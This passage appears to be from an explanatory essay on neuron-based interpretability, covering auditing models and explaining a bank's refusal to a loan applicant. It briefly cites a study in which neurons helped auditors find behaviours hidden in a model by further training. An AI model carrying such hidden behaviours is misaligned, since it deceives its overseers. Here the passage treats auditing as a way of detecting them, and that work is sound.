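Cammarata expects the work to get easier as it goes on, like a crossword, because each explained neuron narrows down what its neighbours could be doing. AI agents can also do most of the interpreting. Partial explanations of a model are already somewhat useful. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that neurons help an auditor discover behaviours hidden in a model by further training. Neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained for the purpose.

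An auditor looking for one hidden behaviour needs only the neurons involved in it, while a refused applicant needs to know that her explanation leaves out nothing important. If an AI agent condenses 286,000 descriptions into a paragraph for her, that paragraph is a post-hoc explanation. The bank would have to test it against the network, as it would test the rules from a surrogate tree.
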